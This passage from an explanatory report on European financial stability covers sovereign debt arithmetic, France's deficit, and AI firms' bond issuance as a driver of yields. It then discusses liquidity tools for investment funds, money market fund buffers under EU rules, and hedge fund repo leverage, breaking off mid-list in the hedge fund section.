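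A government with debt of 115% of GDP, average interest of 2% and growth of 3% can run a primary deficit of 1.15% of GDP every year without raising its debt ratio, because (2% − 3%) × 115% = −1.15%. If average interest rises to 3%, the government must balance its primary budget to keep the ratio stable. At 4%, it needs a primary surplus of 1.15% of GDP. Roubini's *Can Bond Vigilantes Prevent the Next Debt Crisis?* describes the favourable case, in which the ratio falls by itself because growth exceeds the interest rate and the primary deficit is not too large.

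Average interest rises slowly, because a government pays the new rate only on what it borrows anew. If the same government refinances an eighth of its debt each year, it replaces bonds worth 14.4% of GDP. A one-point rise in rates then costs it about 0.14% of GDP in the first year, 0.29% in the second and 0.58% in the fourth. Only after eight years, when all the debt has rolled over, does it pay the full 1.15%. (This ignores new borrowing, which pays the higher rate from the start.)

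The delay helps explain why debt can look manageable well after yields have risen, and why ministers are tempted to wait. Its length depends on the maturity of the bonds. According to Radiocor, the ECB found that governments, particularly the most indebted, have been issuing more short-term debt. This keeps costs down for now but leaves them more exposed to a change in investor sentiment. A government that refinances a quarter of its debt each year pays 0.29% of GDP more in the first year and the full amount in the fourth.

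The formula gives a rough estimate of how much consolidation is overdue in France. The overall deficit already includes interest, so the yearly change in the debt ratio is approximately the deficit minus the product of nominal growth and the debt ratio. If France ran a deficit of 5.4% of GDP again in 2027 with nominal growth of 2.5%, its debt ratio would rise by about 2.4 points, the same increase the finance ministry expects. To stop the rise, France would have to cut the deficit to about 3% of GDP. This matches the EU's limit, but the figure would change with debt or growth.

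Lower spreads would help with only part of this. On 22 October, France was paying 5.11% and Germany about 3.4%, a difference of 1.74 points. France plans to sell about €340 billion of medium- and long-term bonds in 2027, and removing that premium would save about €5.9 billion a year on them, or roughly 0.2% of GDP. That saving would be useful but small next to a gap of 2.4%.

Dabla-Norris and Valdes apply the same arithmetic to the world. Governments have a combined primary deficit of about 3.3% of global GDP in 2026 and would need to cut it to about 2.6% to stabilise the debt ratio. Because debt keeps rising in the meantime, they would then need a further cut of similar size in the following years. The two economists also cite IMF research showing that a rise in central bank rates worsens deficits more when debt is already high. The best argument for urgency is that each year of waiting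 enlarges the adjustment, even if hedge funds never panic and sell their bonds.

### Do AI companies crowd governments out?

Vujčić also raised AI companies' borrowing as a possible cause of high yields, asking whether it might compete with governments for capital, push up financing costs or "crowd out other investment".

The idea has some official support. Dabla-Norris and Valdes list stronger investment demand and AI-linked expectations of higher growth among the forces behind higher yields. The Bank of England says that AI investment "may be contributing" to higher real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates worldwide. Radiocor reports that the ECB counts AI-related corporate bonds among the factors weakening demand for long-term government debt. This is plausible because the insurers and pension funds that buy the hyperscalers' long-term bonds are also natural buyers of thirty-year government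 debt.

The size of the effect in Europe is less clear. The hyperscalers' roughly €40 billion of euro bonds is less than an eighth of what France alone plans to sell in 2027. Their much larger dollar borrowing also matters, because capital crosses borders. But the timing of the rise in yields fits the war better than AI, since the companies were already borrowing heavily in 2025 and yields rose most clearly after energy prices jumped.

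AI borrowing also explains little of what happened to France in particular, because a shortage of savings should raise French and German yields by about the same amount. It may still widen the gap between them slightly, since investors who used to accept French risk for a little extra yield can now find that yield in many places, including Amazon bonds. Wei Li's team at the investment firm BlackRock, whom Qi cites, calculates that more than 80% of the world's bonds now yield over 4%, up from 6.3% five years ago.

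If AI raises interest rates because it makes economies grow faster, a country that shares in the growth may be no worse off, since both the interest rate and the growth rate in the debt formula would rise. The more troubling possibility for Europe is that its countries adopt AI slowly and pay the higher interest without the growth. A collapse of the AI boom would not clearly help governments either. It might send investors back to safe bonds, but Hedgeweek reports Vujčić's warning that a large fall in AI share prices could reduce consumption in Europe by about one percentage point, which would reduce tax revenue.

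On this evidence, AI borrowing adds to the pressure on yields, though probably only slightly so far, and Vujčić was right to leave it as a question.

### Defence, investment and the case against cutting now

European governments have promised to spend much more on defence, while the ECB wants smaller deficits. NATO members agreed in 2025 to aim to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, including 1.5% on related items such as infrastructure. In a November 2025 speech that the BIS (2025) republished, de Guindos called the extra defence spending "much-needed" but warned that breaches of the new EU fiscal framework could test investors' confidence, especially in countries with fragile politics. His description closely fits France in October 2026.

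The EU's 2024 fiscal framework keeps the old limits of 3% of GDP for deficits and 60% for debt, but each government now agrees on a ceiling for the growth of its spending over four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. For defence, governments can apply to exceed the ceiling by up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028. The exemption lets them avoid a dispute with the European Commission, but borrowing for defence still adds to their debt and interest costs like any other borrowing.

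Some economists object that spending cuts can raise the debt ratio they are meant to lower. If the government in the earlier example, with debt of 115% of GDP, cuts spending by 1% of GDP, GDP might fall by 1% as a result and tax revenue by 0.5% of GDP. The deficit would then shrink by only 0.5% of GDP. The fall in GDP would also add about 1.2 points to the debt ratio, which would end the year some 0.7 points higher than without the cut. If GDP fell by only half as much, the ratio would end slightly lower than without the cut. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how strongly the economy reacts, and forecasters badly underestimated that reaction in the early 2010s, when much of Europe was cutting in a slump.

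Gentiloni, Manuel and Mohieldin (2026) argue in their commentary *日益临近的全球债务危机* ("The Approaching Global Debt Crisis") that austerity cannot be the only remedy. Paolo Gentiloni was the EU's economy commissioner until 2024, and all three co-chair a UN expert group on debt. They write mostly about developing countries, but their reasoning also applies elsewhere: a country ultimately repays its debts out of what it can produce, so a government that cuts productive public investment to please its lenders may leave those lenders worse off. They do not reject fiscal discipline, but they are more concerned with what governments cut than with whether they cut.

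The objection about timing had less force in late 2026 than in 2012. Xinhua reports that the euro area economy grew by 0.4% in the third quarter, which means it was not in a slump. Inflation was too high, so somewhat weaker demand would have helped the ECB and might have let it raise rates by less, which would have lowered governments' interest costs. But a central bank that is raising rates will not be cutting them to cushion a recession if governments consolidate too much. The ECB also expected the economy's protection against the energy shock, such as the oil reserves that governments had been drawing on, to weaken.

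"Overdue" can therefore sensibly be read as a call for a credible plan spread over several years that largely protects public investment, instead of one harsh budget. Dabla-Norris and Valdes recommend much the same for highly indebted advanced economies, with concrete measures set out in medium-term plans that rest on realistic assumptions. The last condition matters because the French watchdog had complained of unrealistic assumptions when the October selling began.

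## Investment funds: matching withdrawal terms to the assets held

Whether a fall in AI shares or French bonds leads to forced sales by funds depends partly on how quickly they have promised to repay investors. Most European funds sold to the public are open-ended, meaning investors can ask for their money back (a redemption) at set intervals, usually every working day. Shares in large companies sell quickly, but a corporate bond may go weeks without trading, an office building takes months to sell, and there may be no buyer for a private loan before it falls due. A fund has a liquidity mismatch if it promises to repay investors faster than it can sell its assets at a fair price.

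A fund can reduce the mismatch by holding assets that are easier to sell or by making investors wait longer to withdraw their money. As Morningstar reports it, Vujčić's request about withdrawal terms mainly concerned the waiting period.

### Why it pays to leave first

A fund normally pays departing investors their share of its assets at that day's market prices. Those prices don't include the discount the fund may have to accept if it sells a lot of bonds quickly, so the remaining investors bear that cost.

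Suppose a bond fund has €1 billion in assets, including 5% in cash, and can sell bonds quickly only at 3% below the quoted price. If investors withdraw 10% of the money, the fund pays out its €50 million in cash and has to raise another €50 million. It does so by selling bonds quoted at about €51.5 million, losing about €1.5 million. The remaining investors bear that loss, which is about 0.17% of their €900 million.

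If investors withdraw 30%, the manager has to raise €250 million and loses about €7.7 million. The remaining investors bear that loss, which is about 1.1% of their €700 million. Withdrawals have tripled, but the loss to each remaining investor has risen more than sixfold, because cash covers a smaller share of the withdrawals and fewer investors are left to share the loss. In practice, the discount would probably grow too. If it were 5% instead of 3%, the remaining investors would lose about 1.9%.

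An investor has reason to leave a fund only if they expect others to leave, in which case they should try to leave first. *Assessing the macroprudential impact of liquidity management tools for investment funds* (Baena, Sydow and Wiersema, 2026), a box in the May 2026 Review, explains that this race can speed up the spiral of forced sales and falling prices.

This incentive is much weaker than the one behind a bank run. A depositor who arrives late at a failing bank can lose everything above the insured amount, whereas the late investor here loses 1.1%. Many savers would not notice 0.17%, and might pay more than that in tax if they sold. But an insurer with €50 million in the fund would save about €550,000 by leaving before the others. The advantage therefore matters most in funds with hard-to-sell assets and large professional investors.

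### Cash, withdrawals and borrowed money

The ECB titled the relevant part of the November Review "Rising leverage and redemption pressures could expose liquidity vulnerabilities in investment funds". In the May edition, the ECB reported that euro area bond funds held around 4% of their assets in cash in early 2026, down from slightly below 6% in early 2020. Equity funds' cash holdings fell from 4% to about 2% over the same period. In the example above, when a tenth of the money leaves, the remaining investors would lose about 0.14% if the fund held 6% in cash and about 0.21% if it held 4%. The ECB found that funds' holdings of other liquid assets, such as government bonds, had generally declined as well.

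Using monthly data from 2002 to 2023, the ECB estimated that an especially severe geopolitical shock leads investors to withdraw 4.3% of net assets from corporate bond funds within six months, and 3.6% from equity funds. A typical bond fund's cash would nearly cover the bond fund withdrawals, and interest payments and maturing bonds would bring in more over the six months, so on these estimates the average fund could cope with the average severe shock.

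The ECB has better evidence of a problem in high-yield funds, which lend to riskier companies. During the tariff turmoil of April 2025, their outflows exceeded their average cash buffers. The ECB inferred that some of them "may have had to resort to precautionary or even forced asset sales". High-yield funds also had rapid outflows when the war in the Middle East began, though in May 2026 the ECB described outflows from equity and corporate bond funds as relatively limited.

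Private credit funds own even less liquid assets, but most in the euro area avoid the mismatch by not allowing withdrawals during the fund's life. At the end of 2024, 79% were closed-ended in this way. In the United States, where more of these funds allow withdrawals, requests in early 2026 often exceeded the funds' limits.

Borrowing makes withdrawals harder for a fund to meet. Suppose a fund has €150 million of assets, financed by €100 million from investors and €50 million in loans. If investors withdraw €10 million and the fund wants to keep the same leverage, it must sell €15 million of assets, because it also has to repay €5 million of its loans. Derivatives can have a similar effect, because a fund that loses money on them must pay its trading partners at the same time as its investors.

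### What each tool does

Several tools reduce investors' incentive to withdraw before others. Some give fund managers more time to meet withdrawals, and others charge departing investors for the costs of their withdrawals.

A notice period requires investors to announce a withdrawal, say, 30 days ahead. If the extra time lets the manager in the example sell at a discount of 1% instead of 3%, the loss to remaining investors when 30% of the money leaves falls from 1.1% to about 0.36%. Investors also usually receive the price on the day they leave, so they can't lock in an earlier price by giving notice. But those who need their money have to wait, even in normal times.

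Less frequent dealing works in a similar way. If a fund lets investors withdraw only once a month, everyone who asks during that month leaves on the same day at the same price, so an investor who hears bad news on the 3rd has no advantage over one who hears it on the 20th. Investors may still rush to make one month's date rather than wait for the next.

Swing pricing lowers the fund's price on days when many investors leave, so that those investors bear the cost of the asset sales they cause. In the example, the manager would pay departing investors 1.5% less than the quoted value if a tenth of the money left, and 2.5% less if 30% did. The remaining investors would then lose nothing on the sales, and nobody would gain by leaving first. But this works only if the manager estimates the discount correctly, which is hardest when bonds have stopped trading. An anti-dilution levy has the same aim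 but is a separate charge.

A redemption fee is simpler because the fund can set it in advance. A fixed fee of 1%, kept in the fund, would cut the loss in the 30% case from 1.1% to about 0.7%. But it would be too small in a panic and would charge investors unnecessarily on a quiet day.

A gate limits how much money investors can withdraw from a fund at once. If investors ask to withdraw 30% of the fund and the gate is set at 10%, each receives a third of what they asked for and waits for the rest. This slows the fund's asset sales, but investors who expect a gate have a reason to ask early and to ask for more than they need.

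A suspension stops all withdrawals, which ends the rush to withdraw first from that fund. But investors who need cash may sell other assets, and those in similar funds may leave before their own manager suspends withdrawals too. Suspensions are familiar in property funds, and ESMA's *TRV Risk Monitor* (2026), published in September, includes a study of property funds that suspended redemptions.

### What EU law requires

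Two EU directives govern most European funds. One covers UCITS, the standard type sold to the public, and the other covers the managers of almost all other funds, including property, hedge and private credit funds. Directive (EU) 2024/927 amended both. National governments had until 16 April 2026 to write the changes into their own laws, so a fund's exact duties depend on the country that authorised it.

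Under the directive, the manager of an open-ended fund must choose at least two tools in advance and explain in the fund's documents when it would use them. The options are gates, longer notice periods, redemption fees, swing pricing, anti-dilution levies, dual pricing (one price for investors who join and a lower one for those who leave) and redemption in kind, in which a professional investor receives securities instead of cash. A manager can't choose swing pricing and dual pricing as its only two tools because they have nearly the same effect. Money market funds need only one tool. In exceptional circumstances, any open-ended fund may also suspend withdrawals or move assets it can't sell or value into a separate "side pocket".

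ESMA drafted technical standards that define how each tool works. Its guidelines encourage managers to consider choosing one tool that limits or delays withdrawals and one that charges for them. The standards have applied to new funds since April 2026, but older funds have until 16 April 2027 to comply. The new regime was therefore only partly in operation when Vujčić spoke in November 2026, and no serious market stress had tested it in full.

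Managers make nearly all the decisions under these rules. A national authority can order a fund to suspend withdrawals or end a suspension, but only in exceptional circumstances, when investors or financial stability are at risk, and after consulting the manager.

### What the ECB wants beyond the directive

The tools in the directive mostly come into use once investors are withdrawing their money. If a property fund offers daily withdrawals, its investors may count on them until the fund uses its gate to limit them. The ECB wants funds to set withdrawal terms that suit their assets from the start.

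An international standard for this already exists. In December 2023 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the major economies, revised its recommendations on open-ended funds, and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, issued guidance on charging departing investors. ICI (2024), a trade association for fund managers, cites both in a paper on macroprudential tools. The FSB sorts funds by what they own:

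- A fund that invests mainly in liquid assets can offer daily withdrawals.
- One that invests mainly in less liquid assets, such as many corporate bonds, can also do so if departing investors bear the cost of leaving.
- A fund with 30% or more in illiquid assets, such as property, should let investors out less often or require long notice.

In its May Review, the ECB reported that the EU still had work to do on classifying funds this way. In 2025, Patrick Montagner, a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, had asked the EU to adopt the agreed reforms "swiftly". His article, *Risk assessment, regulation and supervision*, appeared in the same issue of the Eurofi Magazine as Mazzaferro (2025).

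The ECB's more controversial request is for a new legal power that would let authorities act before a crisis against liquidity mismatch in a whole group of funds, for example by setting longer notice periods for all of them. It compares this with Article 25 of the directive on alternative fund managers, which already lets national authorities limit those funds' leverage when it endangers the financial system. Ireland has used Article 25 twice, according to AREF, a British association of property funds, including to limit the leverage of Irish property funds. When Ireland's central bank introduced that limit in 2022, it also told the funds that it generally expected at least 12 months between an investor's withdrawal request and the payment. The 12-month period was guidance, because Article 25 covers leverage and not withdrawal terms.

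For private credit funds, the ECB asks for longer minimum notice periods and fewer withdrawal dates, and questions whether some of them should be open-ended. It suggests reconsidering "recent regulatory changes" that allow them to be. These may include Directive 2024/927, which lets a fund that makes loans be open-ended if its manager can show that it handles liquidity well enough.

In *Macroprudential liquidity tools for investment funds* (2018), Cominetta, Lambert and colleagues assessed possible designs for such tools, calling their discussion preliminary.

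### What happened in March 2020

The most useful test so far was the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many investors wanted cash at once. According to the ECB, about 140 funds in the European Economic Area suspended redemptions between March and May 2020. That was well under 1% of Europe's tens of thousands of funds. Some suspended because they faced too many withdrawals, and others because they couldn't determine what their assets were worth.

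A count of suspensions leaves out the funds that met all withdrawals by selling bonds quickly. Lennart Dekker, Luis Molestina Vivar and two colleagues studied such sales in an ECB working paper, using euro area funds that on average kept at least half of their portfolios in corporate bonds. Central Banking's *Liquidity buffers had mixed impact during Covid-19, ECB paper finds* reports that funds with larger buffers made fewer fire sales early in the crisis, but that the buffers had less effect at its peak. The early result supports the ECB because it suggests that a fund's own preparation, and not just the state of the market, affected how much it sold. The later result suggests that no buffer of ordinary size would have been enough once the whole market froze.

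The vulnerable funds were similar in the United States. In *Financial Fragility in the COVID-19 Crisis* (2021), Antonio Falato, Itay Goldstein and Ali Hortaçsu used daily data on corporate bond funds and found that those with illiquid assets had the heaviest outflows. They also found that the Federal Reserve's programme to buy corporate bonds helped to reverse the outflows, especially at the most fragile funds.

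In *Swing Pricing and Fragility in Open-End Mutual Funds* (2022), Jin, Kacperczyk and colleagues studied investors' transactions in British corporate bond funds. They found that swing pricing, which charges departing investors, removed the advantage of withdrawing first and significantly reduced withdrawals under stress. In calm periods the effect reversed, because the adjustments make a fund's returns more erratic, which some investors dislike. This helps explain why a manager might hesitate to adopt swing pricing alone.

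Baena and colleagues studied the effect on the whole system using an agent-based model, which simulates how banks, funds and other institutions react to losses and to one another. They ran the adverse scenario from the EU's 2025 bank stress test, then applied gates or anti-dilution levies to second-round redemptions, the withdrawals that follow from the first wave of losses. According to Cyprus Mail's *Liquidity tools mitigate risks without harming banks, analysis shows* (2026), both tools prevented the most extreme losses among funds and barely affected banks' capital ratios. Departing investors paid levies of about 5% of second-round redemptions. Banks paid about a tenth of that, and most of the rest moved from one fund to another, since funds often invest in each other.

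In the simulation, funds used the tools strictly and consistently, but real managers may delay using them for fear of frightening their clients. The tools also applied only to the second round, so the simulation provides little evidence about investors who rush to withdraw in the first round because they expect a gate.

### The industry's objections

In *Label First, Evidence Later*, a direct reply to the ECB, ICI argues that funds were "navigating stressed markets, not causing them" in 2020. It cites later research, including a large Bank of England exercise, that traces severe stress mainly to traders who stop supplying liquidity, and to margin demands and leveraged positions elsewhere. ICI favours targeted reforms over a macroprudential redesign, and points out that regulators have spent five years introducing such reforms.

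ICI is right that most funds paid their investors, and probably right that leveraged traders did more damage per euro than ordinary bond funds. But the ECB's complaint is that funds' sales made the crisis worse, which can be true even if funds did not start it. Central banks also helped funds meet withdrawals in 2020. The Federal Reserve and the ECB had promised to buy bonds on a huge scale, and nobody knows how many more funds would have suspended withdrawals without that help.

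The Bank of England exercise also gives some support to the other side. François Haas of the Banque de France, writing in the same magazine issue as Mazzaferro, concluded from it that firms can overestimate how much liquidity others will provide under stress and underestimate how far prices fall when everyone sells similar assets. A manager who makes those mistakes will think daily withdrawals are safer than they are.

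Fund managers also argue that investors value being able to withdraw money on any day, and that savers who lose this right may keep their money in bank accounts, which would work against the EU's aim of moving savings into capital markets. This is a strong argument against long notice periods for ordinary share funds, which can sell their assets quickly, but a much weaker one for funds that hold property or private loans, which can offer daily withdrawals only as long as few investors use them.

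The call for rules that fit each type of fund has support among regulators. Tajinder Singh of IOSCO, also writing in that issue, considered the term "NBFI" so broad that sweeping policy proposals were often inappropriate. The ECB's plan to set notice periods for particular groups of funds partly addresses this concern, and is closer to ICI's "targeted" reforms than the tone of the dispute suggests. The ECB and ICI still disagree about who should decide the terms. A manager knows the fund's assets and clients better than any authority, and publicly announcing longer notice periods at a bad time could cause investors to rush to withdraw. But a manager who introduces a long notice period alone risks losing clients to a rival that still offers next-day withdrawals. An authority could remove that disadvantage by setting the same terms for all comparable funds in a calm year.

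## Money market funds: larger and more usable liquidity buffers

Companies, insurers and pension funds use money market funds to hold cash they may need the next day, to pay wages or meet a demand for collateral. A long notice period would defeat that purpose, so Vujčić asked the funds for larger buffers that are "more usable in times of stress", as Morningstar quotes him, rather than slower withdrawals.

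Larger buffers and more usable buffers are separate demands. A fund can hold plenty of liquid assets that its manager refuses to use, because letting the buffer fall below a legal minimum may alarm investors. The manager then meets withdrawals by selling other assets, which the buffer was supposed to prevent. A higher minimum would enlarge the buffer but would not make the manager more willing to use it.

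### What the funds hold and who uses them

Money market funds lend for short periods by buying commercial paper (short-term debt of banks and companies), certificates of deposit (bank deposits that investors can trade) and Treasury bills, and by lending cash overnight against bonds. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (May 2026), the EU had 455 such funds with about €1.95 trillion in assets at the end of 2024, 45% more than in 2019. Nearly all the funds are in Ireland, Luxembourg and France, and more than half of the assets are in dollars or pounds. Professional investors own 90% of the assets.

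Some of these investors are much more likely than others to leave all at once. The fund manager can forecast withdrawals by a pension scheme that collects contributions and pays pensions on fixed dates. An investor with derivatives may keep cash in the fund for margin, the collateral that traders post against possible losses. It withdraws that cash when markets move against it, probably on the same day as everyone else with a similar position. A sharp fall in AI shares or government bonds could therefore cause large withdrawals from money market funds that own neither.

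### Fund types and their minimums

The EU's Money Market Funds Regulation of 2017 distinguishes three types of fund by how they price their shares.

A constant net asset value (CNAV) fund keeps its price fixed and must hold at least 99.5% of its assets in government debt, loans secured on such debt, or cash. A low-volatility (LVNAV) fund can hold bank and company paper and still offer a stable price, but it must let the price move if the market value of its assets differs from their book value by more than 0.2%. The price of a variable (VNAV) fund always follows the market.

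All three must hold minimum shares of daily and weekly liquid assets, roughly those that turn into cash within one and five working days respectively. CNAV and LVNAV funds can also count some government debt that matures within 190 days towards the weekly minimum.

| Fund type | Daily minimum | Weekly minimum | Average weekly assets, 2020–2025 | Weekly assets at the 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
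| CNAV | 10% | 30% | 59% | 41% |
| LVNAV | 10% | 30% | 50% | 43% |
| Short-term VNAV | 7.5% | 15% | 35% | 22% |
| Standard VNAV | 7.5% | 15% | 24% | 16% |

The Commission's averages, calculated from ESMA data, are well above the minimums. Standard VNAV funds, which may buy longer-dated paper than the others, are the only type in which a sizeable group stays close to the legal minimum.

### Why a large buffer can go unused

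Suppose an LVNAV fund has €10 billion in assets, 35% of them weekly liquid, and investors withdraw €1.5 billion. If the manager pays them entirely from the €3.5 billion of weekly liquid assets, €2 billion of these assets remain in a fund of €8.5 billion, and their share falls to about 23.5%. To keep that share at 30%, the fund must hold €2.55 billion in weekly liquid assets. The manager can then use only €0.95 billion and has to sell €0.55 billion of less liquid paper, possibly in a market with hardly any buyers.

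Now suppose that the law requires 40% and the fund holds 45%, the same five-point margin. It has €4.5 billion of weekly assets and must keep €3.4 billion, so it can use €1.1 billion. The extra €1 billion of liquid assets lets the manager use only €0.15 billion more. If the minimum had stayed at 30%, the fund could have paid out the whole €1.5 billion and still had a ratio of about 35%.

Managers have a reason to keep weekly assets above 30%. If a CNAV or LVNAV fund's weekly assets fall below that level and investors withdraw more than 10% of the fund in a single day, the board must consider charging a fee, limiting withdrawals with a gate, or suspending them, though it may decide to do nothing. If weekly assets fall below 10%, the board must charge a fee or suspend withdrawals. In the first example, the 30% rule applies if the €1.5 billion leaves in one day, but not if it leaves evenly over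 a week.

Investors know these rules, and many ask their funds for frequent information. A company with €100 million in a fund that yields 2% a year gives up about €5,500 of interest by leaving a day early. If it sees even a 1% chance of a 1% fee, staying has an expected cost of €10,000. A gate could be worse for a company with wages to pay that week. This incentive to leave adds to the usual advantage of leaving any fund before others do, and it grows as the ratio nears 30%.

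Selling paper to protect the ratio brings an LVNAV fund closer to its other limit. After the sale in the first example, the fund still has €5.95 billion of less liquid paper. If the price of that paper fell by just under 0.3%, the fund would lose €17 million, or 0.2% of its value, and could no longer keep its stable price. ESMA described how hard it is to meet both limits under stress in a 2021 report.

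### The run of March 2020

Investors withdrew about €85 billion from LVNAV funds, or 16% of the funds' assets, between 11 and 25 March 2020, when the pandemic reached Europe, according to the ECB study *How effective is the EU Money Market Fund Regulation?* (Capotă, Grill and colleagues, 2021). VNAV funds lost €34 billion, or 7%, while CNAV funds, which hold government debt, took in money. Yet the average share of weekly liquid assets fell by only one percentage point in LVNAV funds and three in VNAV funds, so the economists concluded that managers had used their buffers "only to a very limited extent".

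That is somewhat too strong, because the ratio understates how much of their buffers the funds used. If an LVNAV fund starts with €45 of weekly assets in every €100, loses €16 to withdrawals and ends at 44%, it has about €37 of weekly assets left. The €8 drop is half of what investors withdrew. For a VNAV fund that starts at 30%, the drop is about 70% of withdrawals. These starting points are assumptions, and maturing paper keeps refilling the buffer. The contrast between the two types still supports the ECB economists, because the rule about fees and gates does not apply to VNAV funds, and their managers were more willing to use their buffers.

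Capotă and colleagues also studied daily withdrawals from 63 funds. Funds with fewer weekly assets attracted more money in calm periods but lost more in a crisis. LVNAV funds whose market value had drifted towards the 0.2% limit lost about two percentage points more of their assets the next day than other LVNAV funds. This result held after the economists allowed for earlier withdrawals, which might have caused the drift.

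Investors also had reasons to withdraw other than fear of a threshold. In a box in the same study, Linda Fache Rousová and three colleagues found signs that Dutch pension funds and insurers were using money market funds to handle margin on their derivatives. French companies always withdraw cash in March to pay taxes, but outflows from French funds rose from €7 billion in March 2019 to about €48 billion in March 2020. To meet withdrawals, euro area funds reduced their securities by around €70 billion in the first quarter, 8% of the total. Some asked banks to buy back short-term paper they had issued. Issuance of new paper dried up, and the stress eased only after central banks intervened, including the ECB, which started its pandemic bond purchases on 26 March.

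The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the interpretation and implementation of certain legal provisions* (2026) gives a more favourable account of the same weeks, reporting that no EU fund charged a fee, imposed a gate or suspended withdrawals. Withdrawals were also very uneven. Among large dollar LVNAV funds, about 6% lost more than 30% of their assets over roughly five weeks, while 10% had no withdrawals.

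One LVNAV fund lost 45% of its assets, but its weekly liquidity ratio never fell below 30%. The European Commission presents this as evidence that funds can rebuild their buffers under pressure. It is equally good evidence for the ECB's complaint, since the manager treated the buffer as untouchable even as the fund lost nearly half its assets. The Commission acknowledges that LVNAV funds may have had to sell less liquid assets to protect the ratio, which pushed the funds' market value away from the stable price.

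Margin calls played a larger part in September 2022, when British government bond prices plunged and pension funds with leveraged strategies needed collateral. The median sterling LVNAV fund lost 9% of its assets in a week, and the worst-hit 1% lost almost 37%. Other sterling funds, whose clients had no such collateral to post, took in money.

### From the 2021 proposals to the 2026 guidance

Capotă and colleagues suggested removing the link between the weekly minimum and the possible suspension of withdrawals. They repeated this in *Is the EU Money Market Fund Regulation fit for purpose?* (2023), where they asked for buffers that were both larger and usable, much as Vujčić did three years later.

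The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) had meanwhile turned similar ideas into a formal request. In December 2021 it recommended that the Commission propose legislation to:

- give every LVNAV fund a variable price;
- repeal the 30% and 10% triggers for fees, gates and suspensions;
- raise the liquidity requirements for LVNAV and VNAV funds, with part of the buffer in government debt;
- let managers go below those requirements in market-wide stress if they tell their supervisor at once.

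It also asked for tools that charge departing investors, and for better data and stress tests.

The Commission replied in July 2023 that the regulation had held up in March 2020 and did not need revising. The ESRB's *Compliance Report of Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2025) graded the Commission "materially non-compliant". It found that the Commission had used Directive 2024/927 to act on only one of the four main recommendations, the one on charging departing investors. In December 2025 the ESRB's chair, Lagarde, still named money market funds as a gap in regulation, according to the Debrecen Sun's *ESRB Chair Christine Lagarde emphasizes system-wide financial stability and regulatory vigilance* (2025).

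In May 2026 the Commission addressed both size and usability through guidance, without changing the law. It set benchmarks for weekly assets of 40% at CNAV and LVNAV funds and 20% at VNAV funds. A fund below its benchmark breaks no rule, but its risk managers and supervisor should watch it more closely. The guidance also confirms that CNAV and LVNAV funds may temporarily fall below 30% under stress without imposing a fee or gate, provided they restore the buffer as soon as possible. This exemption ends below 10%.

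The benchmarks will change little at most LVNAV funds, since three-quarters of them already held more than 43%. They matter more for standard VNAV funds, a quarter of which held 16% or less.

The 40% figure also depends on whether managers are willing to use the buffer. The Commission tested it against withdrawals of 30% in a week, assuming that funds sold no other assets and kept their daily assets above the minimum. It did not require them to keep weekly assets above 30%. A €10 billion fund that starts with 40% in weekly assets and uses them to pay out €3 billion has €1 billion of them left, or 14% of the remaining €7 billion, before more paper comes within a week of maturing. If the manager insists on keeping 30%, the fund must sell €1.1 billion of other paper, which the benchmark was meant to prevent.

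The notice is unlikely to make managers more willing. Boards could already choose to do nothing under the 2017 regulation, and the ESRB judged that flexibility insufficient in 2025 because investors might still leave for fear that a board would act. The guidance may reassure a board that its supervisor will tolerate a ratio of 25%, but it doesn't assure a corporate treasurer that the board will do nothing. Investors might even start to treat 40% as another warning threshold.

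The legal minimums had not changed when Vujčić spoke, and supervisors had taken over the work on liquidity buffers. Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF (2026), consulted in June on guidance about liquid asset levels.

### The case against new legal limits

Investors and fund managers told the Commission that LVNAV funds are useful because they behave like deposits. A treasurer who puts in €50 million can take out €50 million without recording a small gain or loss each time. They said that with a variable price, these funds might disappear, leaving companies with fewer places to keep their cash. The ESRB replies that the resemblance to a deposit is the problem, because investors who think they own cash run when they learn they don't. It adds that the United States imposed variable prices on comparable institutional funds in 2016, and those funds survived.

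The American example is less comforting than the ESRB suggests, because the ESRB itself admits that investors moved "massively" to government funds. Money that leaves LVNAV funds for government debt no longer finances banks and companies. In 2020 money market funds held about 40% of the short-term debt securities of euro area non-financial companies, so European firms could lose an important lender. This is a good reason for caution about both variable prices and compulsory holdings of government debt.

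The Commission also argues that funds differ too much for higher binding minimums, since many will never face withdrawals like those in its test and managers know their clients. British fund managers made the same point successfully. The Financial Conduct Authority had considered a weekly minimum of 50% for all funds, but most respondents questioned it, and the regulator instead planned guidance with the same 40% and 20% levels as the EU's, according to International Adviser's *FCA proposes new rules for money market funds*. The ESRB objects that managers have no reason to consider the damage that their funds' sales do to others. It also questions whether the funds would have avoided suspensions in March 2020 without the central banks' help.

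These objections mostly concern larger buffers and variable prices. They apply much less to repealing the 30% trigger, which would not require any fund to hold more government debt or give up its stable price. The Commission acknowledged the trigger as a vulnerability in 2023, and the ESRB reads the responses to a 2024 consultation as favourable to removing the link. Investors may still flee a fund with a falling ratio because they fear it will run out of cash. But repeal would remove a reason to run that the law created, with little apparent drawback beyond the time it takes to amend a regulation.

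## Hedge funds: leverage limits and minimum haircuts

Money market funds and other open-ended funds have to sell assets when investors leave. A hedge fund usually lets investors withdraw money only once a month or once a quarter, after notice, but it may have to repay its lenders the next morning. Vujčić's request about hedge funds therefore concerned their borrowing. Morningstar quotes him as saying that stronger safeguards for these funds entail "considering leverage limits, minimum margins or haircut requirements for securities financing transactions". These are loans of cash against securities, or of securities against cash, and the main kind is the repo.

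Vujčić speaks of "considering" these limits, which is weaker than proposing them. In the quoted passage, he gives no level for any of them, and his "or" leaves open which the ECB would prefer. The trade publication FOW covered the speech under a headline firmer than his words, *ECB calls for hedge fund leverage limits and tougher margin safeguards* (Jakubowski, 2026).

To limit a hedge fund's leverage, an authority needs power over the fund or its manager. A minimum haircut applies to each loan, so an authority can impose one if it has power over the lender, which is usually a large bank.

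### How €2 can carry €100 of bonds

Hedge funds use repos to take large positions in government bonds with little of their own money. A common version of the trade has four steps:

1. The fund buys a government bond for €100.
2. It pledges the bond in a repo, selling it to a dealer and agreeing to buy it back soon at a slightly higher price. The dealer pays €98. The missing €2 is the haircut, which protects the dealer if the fund fails and the bond has lost value.
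3. The fund uses the €98 to pay for the bond, so it needs only €2 of its own. It can repeat the purchase with its next €2, and a fund with €100 million could in principle hold €5 billion of bonds.
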